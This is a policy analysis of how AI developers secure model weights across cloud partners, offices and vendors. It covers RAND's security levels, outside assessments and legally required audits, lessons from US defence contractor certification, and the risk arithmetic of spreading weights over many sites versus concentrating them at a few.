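Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the dangers developers describe and what they spend on security, and said they "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". RAND had warned in 2024 that adequate security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

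Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes them as assessments carried out at the two companies, but Anthropic is in a better position to know what access it gave RAND. Its reply doesn't establish how much access RAND had to OpenAI.

An assessor without access can read policies, interview current and former staff, and examine internet-facing systems. This can be enough to show that a company falls short, since it only takes one missing essential control. Anthropic's own documents provide most of the evidence that it falls short. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but the August 2026 risk report puts sophisticated insiders out of scope. The report also excludes state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws, which rules out SL4. According to ai.rud.is,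 the protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher standard.

Anthropic's objection to RAND's method is therefore reasonable but does little to weaken Rosen's conclusion. It casts more doubt on the words "just below", because from outside, a company that has missed one control can look much like one that has missed ten. No outsider could responsibly certify that a developer had reached SL3.

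EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the ratings apply to the companies, not to their models. The ratings also aren't broken down by site, and none of the public accounts explains whether the assessors considered cloud partners' data centres. If a company's security level is that of its worst-protected copy of the weights, an assessor needs internal information about where all the copies are.

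An earlier review shows what access can add, though it covered the risks of automating AI research, not weight security. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of its February risk report that included five passages removed from the public one. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic planned revisions. thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

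### Grades for safety frameworks

Several non-profits publish grades for developers, but these are not security audits. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, with Anthropic at the top. A few criteria concern security. They cover whether a company defines its containment measures for each danger threshold, offers evidence that the measures are sufficient and has outsiders verify them.

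The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of the same month used 35 indicators and a panel of eight experts. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Its six headings include safety frameworks and governance but not weight security.

These ratings reward a company for writing down clear commitments, which is useful because outsiders can later hold the company to them. But the ratings can't detect lapses in security at a site or partner. Anthropic's removal of its detailed security standards in February 2026 should lower its score on a criterion about precise measures, even if its security didn't change. A company could also raise its score by publishing clear commitments that its partners don't keep.

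### Audits that the law requires

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, under SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and requires annual audits from 2028. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. The EU code of practice asks signatories to carry out red-teaming and regular security reviews, and to use outside reviewers for those reviews where their own staff lack the expertise.

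A legal duty on a developer to have an auditor doesn't automatically require its partners to cooperate. The auditor can examine the developer's contracts and logs, but would probably need a cloud company's consent to test that company's own controls. Developers have until 2028 to negotiate that consent.

If an auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer with a vague framework can easily pass. An audit that tested every developer against the same level of attacker would be harder to game, but RAND's levels are not yet precise enough to ensure that two auditors would reach the same verdict.

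### Nearly nine years of checking defence contractors

The US Defense Department has spent years trying to hold tens of thousands of companies to one baseline. Contractors that handle its sensitive but unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a list from the US standards agency that covers areas such as logins, encryption, physical entry and incident response. They must also require the same of subcontractors that handle the information. The deadline was 31 December 2017, but for a long time the department mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied.

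In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. The auditors found weak passwords, missing multi-factor login and poor oversight of outside companies that ran contractors' network defences. They also found that the department did not know how much of its information contractors held, so it had no equivalent of a register of weights.

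From late 2020, contractors had to submit a score, which starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, down to a minimum of minus 203. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was minus 142, but it didn't correct the score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. It had also used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the department's standard.

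The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who lies to get federal money. Whistleblowers who start a successful case receive between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 in a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity. Georgia Tech paid $875,000 in 2025, without admitting liability, over allegations that included reporting a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. A single rating for a large organisation may therefore describe an idealised site rather than any place where its staff work.

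The department's remedy is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which keeps the same 110 requirements for most sensitive information but makes companies show that they meet them. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Under the schedule in the department's rule, the second phase began on 10 November 2026, and new contracts involving such information can now require a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior official at the company must confirm compliance every year. A third phase, which adds government assessors for the most sensitive work, follows in November 2027, and the scheme should apply in full a year later.

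Outside assessors need checking too. In January 2025 the inspector general found that the department had no effective way to ensure these assessors met all the requirements before they were authorised to work.

A developer could copy several parts of this for its smaller vendors: one list of requirements, a score with a known formula, an outside assessor, and a named executive who signs. The incentives would be harder to copy, because a false promise to a private company is normally handled as a contract dispute, without triple damages or a reward for the employee who reports it.

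The comparison fails more seriously for cloud partners. The Defense Department can tell a small parts maker to get certified or lose its main customer. Anthropic can't say that to Amazon, which is its supplier, investor and competitor, and whose chips it couldn't quickly replace. For big cloud companies, the department relies on FedRAMP, a separate government scheme in which one assessment serves many agencies, rather than putting them through CMMC in the same way as other contractors. Even with its own rules for cloud providers, the department failed for nearly a decade to catch Microsoft's use of engineers in China.

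CMMC has to be cheap and standardised because it covers so many firms. But a developer with only three cloud partners can, if they agree, spend months examining each one, using specialists who understand that partner's chips.

### Testing the claim that "all deployments meet SL3"

If a developer claimed in a sales document that every site and partner meets the standard, it would first have to define what counts as a deployment. A labelling vendor's web page gives workers access to the model but stores no weights, so the vendor and a data centre have to prove quite different things.

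| | Cloud partner | Foreign office | Labelling vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Every copy is on dedicated machines, and no third-party service can read it | Few people can read the weights, and the office has vetted them and controls its doors | It has no weights, and protects any sensitive instructions about as well as the developer would |
| Paper evidence | Contract terms on guards, maintenance staff and logs; the provider's SOC 2 report | Vetting dates for each person with access; approvals for each copy | The assignments it holds; its own subcontractors; an outside assessment |
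| Technical evidence | Attestations and key releases for each machine; network traffic | Access logs from central systems; a list of approved devices | Records showing which models its keys can open |
| A test | A red team tries to take a decoy file | A tester asks a local engineer to approve an improper copy | A tester tries a vendor's key on a model outside the assignment |
| Who could refuse | The provider, for anything beneath the rented machines | A works council or the law, for some vetting and monitoring | The vendor, though it would probably lose the work |

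The cloud column depends on a complete list of copies, and the developer can check that list against records that other people keep. If the provider bills the developer for 400 servers running the model in Frankfurt, the key service should have released keys to those 400 and no others, and the register should list them all. If the bill shows 410, somebody has to explain the other ten. This check wouldn't expose a provider that deliberately hid a machine, but it would catch a forgotten test server, which is far more common.

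Even with all this evidence, the claim would probably fail if the developer read RAND literally. The provider guards the building, rather than the developer or a specialist security firm. In Munich, the developer probably can't screen staff every six months. The labelling vendor might pass more easily than the provider or the Munich office, if it really has no weights and the developer gives it few secrets.

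A claim that an auditor could verify would give a date, the number of copies of the weights and their locations, and the kind of attacker the developer tested each site against. It would also list any exceptions to the standard, explain what the developer does instead, and name the person who checked. This detail would make the claim longer and less attractive in a sales document.

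## Should a developer secure every site equally or keep weights at fewer sites?

A developer that has to prove the security of every site holding its weights could make the job easier by having fewer such sites. It has three broad strategies, which it can also mix:

- *One standard everywhere.* Every office, data centre, vendor and tester meets the same baseline, whatever it holds.
- *Tiers by access.* Sites with copies of the weights meet the strictest requirements, and sites where people only use the model meet lighter ones.
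- *Concentration.* The weights stay at a few strongly protected sites. Everyone else works through a restricted interface, software that lets people use or study the model without copying it.

### What one weak site costs

A theft at any one site is enough to lose the weights, so the risk grows with the number of sites that hold them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten sites hold weights, each has a 1 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that all ten get through the year without a theft is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 per cent, which leaves a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one theft.

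| Invented case | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Ten sites at 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine sites at 1%, one at 10% | 17.8% |
| The same, with the other nine improved to 0.5% | 14.0% |
| The same nine at 1%, with the weak site closed | 8.6% |
| Five sites at 1% | 4.9% |

Cutting the weak site's risk to 1 per cent reduces the overall risk by 8.2 percentage points, while halving the risk at each of the other nine sites reduces it by only 3.8 points. Closing the weak site reduces it by 9.1 points, only slightly more than repairing the site, so closure makes sense mainly where repair is impossible or costs more than the site is worth.

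Jang writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that security "reduces to the weakest link", meaning the least secure chip and data centre in use. That is good advice about where to spend money first, but it slightly overstates the point, because total risk also depends on the number of sites. Ten equally secure sites together carry almost ten times the risk of one, and cutting them to five lowers the total about as much as halving the risk at all ten.

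### Why sites fail together

In practice, a developer's sites are not independent, because they usually share its login system, the software that loads the weights, and often the same chips and vendors. A thief who steals the right administrator's account may be able to reach every site, much as one faulty test environment at Irregular affected four developers.

If each site has a 1 per cent chance of theft and the thefts tend to happen together, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites is lower than 9.6 per cent. In the extreme case, where one shared flaw accounts for all the risk, the chance is 1 per cent however many sites there are, so closing eight of the ten would not reduce it. If half of each site's risk comes from a shared flaw, going from ten sites to five lowers the total from 5.4 to 3.0 per cent. That is a reduction of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.7 if the sites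 were independent.

The 1 per cent figure may be wrong in practice, because an inspector who checks the doors, guards and servers at one data centre may not check the login system in San Francisco that controls all ten.

Thieves also choose their targets. If a developer closes five sites and the same attackers turn to the remaining five, the risk at each might double to 2 per cent, which would bring the total back to 9.6 per cent. Concentration therefore lowers the total risk only if the developer makes the remaining sites harder to steal from, for example with the money it saves. If it cut the risk at each of the five to 0.5 per cent, the total would be about 2.5 per cent.

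Some recommended measures are meant to restore some independence. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a single flaw doesn't give a thief the weights. The SL5 Task Force's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), requires every connection between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier.

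### Fewer copies and fewer people

From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends keeping every copy of the weights on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. At SL3 it also limits how many people have access. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data can leave, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them.

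Some of RAND's experts wanted far fewer people to have permission to read the weights. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease the conflict between restricting access and doing research, since researchers who can run an experiment without reading the weights have little reason to ask for that permission.

Thiergart and colleagues go much further for models that need SL5. They put the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, which run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They work instead on a wider network, cut off from the internet, that can include other data centres and a remote office in a city such as San Francisco.

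This approach concentrates the weights without giving the remote office a lighter standard. The draft requires every building on the wider network to meet all the SL5 requirements that apply to it. The San Francisco office would need shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances, and it could have no windows except where safety codes require them. Nobody could bring in a wireless device. At SL5, a developer still has to apply a strict standard everywhere on the network, and it saves money mainly by having fewer sites on that network.

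Confining weights to a few sites could also help countries check that rivals are keeping to international agreements about AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it, or in a small number of others. Inspectors would then know everywhere the model could run and could monitor what it was doing. This would not work if unknown copies existed, however well guarded the known ones were.

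They rate the idea as moderately feasible and estimated in 2024 that it would take one to five years. The security must also stop insiders from the country that runs the data centre, which is a demanding condition. They suggest that countries might have to develop it together. A company's auditor would similarly benefit from having fewer places to check, without needing a treaty.

### What concentration costs

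The need for computing capacity is probably the biggest obstacle to keeping weights at fewer sites. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, demand for two of Anthropic's products surprised the company in 2026, and it rushed to sign deals with SpaceX, Google and others. Nick Patience reported in November 2026 that 62 per cent of companies using Claude had had work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT. Some of those limits depend on the plan a customer pays for, but a developer short of capacity will find it hard to turn down a data centre because its security is merely adequate.

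Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a rough idea of the sales a developer loses by refusing a site. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that average, refusing a site that would have cost $1 billion a quarter means giving up about $2 billion in sales. The true figure could be well above or below this, since the average mixes computing for customers with computing for research. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* says that every server the company switches on sooner could be "wildly profitable".

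It is harder for a developer to refuse *local hosting* on principle, because some customers can legally use a model only if it runs in their own country. Distance matters little for text, since a signal can travel from India to Virginia and back in a fraction of a second. When the US government assesses packages of AI technology for export, Jang wants it to consider whether the accelerators support confidential computing. Confidential computing would make an extra site abroad less dangerous, though the physical attacks of 2025 limit how much a developer can rely on it.

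Research slows down when researchers can't access the weights. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work, need full access to the weights and so wouldn't meet its SL3 rules. Under the SL5 draft, people would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, because the connections are deliberately slow. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training one model across several sites may then be infeasible. They suggest carrying the results of each day's training between buildings, but call the idea speculative.

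Staffing is another difficulty with concentrating weights at fewer sites. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to "move to the desert" to work beside a data centre, and thought that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would reduce the industry's productivity too much. This is an informal judgement, but it comes from someone whose job is to promote strict security. Concentration also does little to protect training methods, which RAND points out can't be centralised the way weights can.

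A developer can become *dependent on one partner* if its few strong sites all belong to the same company. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud partners could put their own computing needs first. Partly to guard against this, it spent years building software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic added SpaceX in 2026, but that either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice, in one case from January 2027. A developer that kept all its weights at SpaceX's sites could have three months to find somewhere else. It could avoid this by using one or two buildings from each of several partners, but it would then have to examine each partner.

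*Physical risk* also becomes more concentrated. Losing one site to a fire, power failure or attack removes a tenth of a developer's capacity if it has ten equal sites, but half if it has two. Drones have already struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Thiergart worries most about sabotage once AI does much of the research itself, because a developer that lost weeks then might never catch up. An encrypted backup elsewhere, with the key held separately, would save the weights but wouldn't replace the chips.

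Several of these drawbacks apply mainly to released models. An unreleased model has no customers waiting for capacity or asking for local hosting, and it is often the one a thief would most want. A developer could keep such a model at two or three sites until release and then allow more, although the restrictions would still affect its researchers.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a developer could start building SL5 sites for running finished models now, using proven technology. These sites would use one-way data links, software that rarely changes and very limited physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. A developer could keep its most dangerous models at these sites, but would still need ordinary data centres to serve millions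 of people.

### Three objections

Tiers work only if the developer puts each site in the right one. Suppose, again with invented figures and independent risks, that three sites hold weights and each has a 1 per cent risk of theft. Seven others hold no weights, but each carries a 0.1 per cent risk that a thief will use it to reach them. The total risk is 3.6 per cent. If one of the seven turns out to have a forgotten copy and a 10 per cent risk, the total rises to 13.2 per cent. Developers make mistakes of this kind. Anthropic left its labelling vendors' platforms out of a risk assessment, and Microsoft forgot about a test account that led to its executives' email.

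A developer can reduce this danger by treating a new site as top-tier until someone has shown that it holds no weights and can't reach any. It should check again whenever the site's work changes. These checks make a tiered system slower and more expensive to run, though probably still cheaper than giving every labelling firm the guards and staff screening of a data centre.

Using one standard everywhere avoids that sorting, but the developer has to write a standard that every partner can meet. When it badly needs a partner's machines, it will be tempted to lower the standard to keep the partner. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* that Anthropic had signed a $10 billion computing agreement with Volta Infra Holdings, a start-up then seven months old. Nothing suggests that Volta's security is poor, but a company that young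 has had little time to test it. No public record shows a developer lowering its standard to suit a partner, though outsiders would be unlikely to see it happen. The best protection is to set the requirements for holding weights before negotiating over capacity, and to give partners that fall short only work that doesn't require the weights.

Detailed public commitments can also become outdated. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft". Everyone else got access through the API. OpenAI has since agreed to rent computing capacity from other cloud companies. It can hardly run its models on their machines without putting weights there, so the 2023 description is almost certainly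 no longer true.

OpenAI described its practice without promising to keep it, and a company shouldn't have to keep an outdated arrangement because it once published it. But outsiders can see the change because the wording was precise. If OpenAI had only claimed strong protection, the claim would still be accurate today and outsiders would learn nothing from it. RAND sees a risk on both sides, because a company can follow a loose framework and stay insecure, while a rigid one can draw attention away from the company's particular weaknesses. A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing a dated statement that lists its exceptions, which an auditor would want anyway, and could then change the controls while keeping the goal.

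### What developers do now

Developers' published practice most resembles setting security by how much access each party has to the weights. Anthropic, for example, gives outside testers only the API and sets extra security terms only for some vendors. Its 2024 plan to give researchers tools without direct access to weights partly resembles keeping weights at fewer sites, but it limits who can reach the weights more than where they are kept. Google DeepMind sets its security tiers by model instead of by site.

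OpenAI's 2023 description came closest to keeping weights at fewer sites, and the industry has since moved the other way. Patience puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $895 billion, the largest of them with Google, SpaceX and Amazon. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres itself through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that the aim is to depend less on competitors, but other companies will still find the buildings and manage them day to day. Unless Anthropic gives up older sites as these open, it will have more places to protect.
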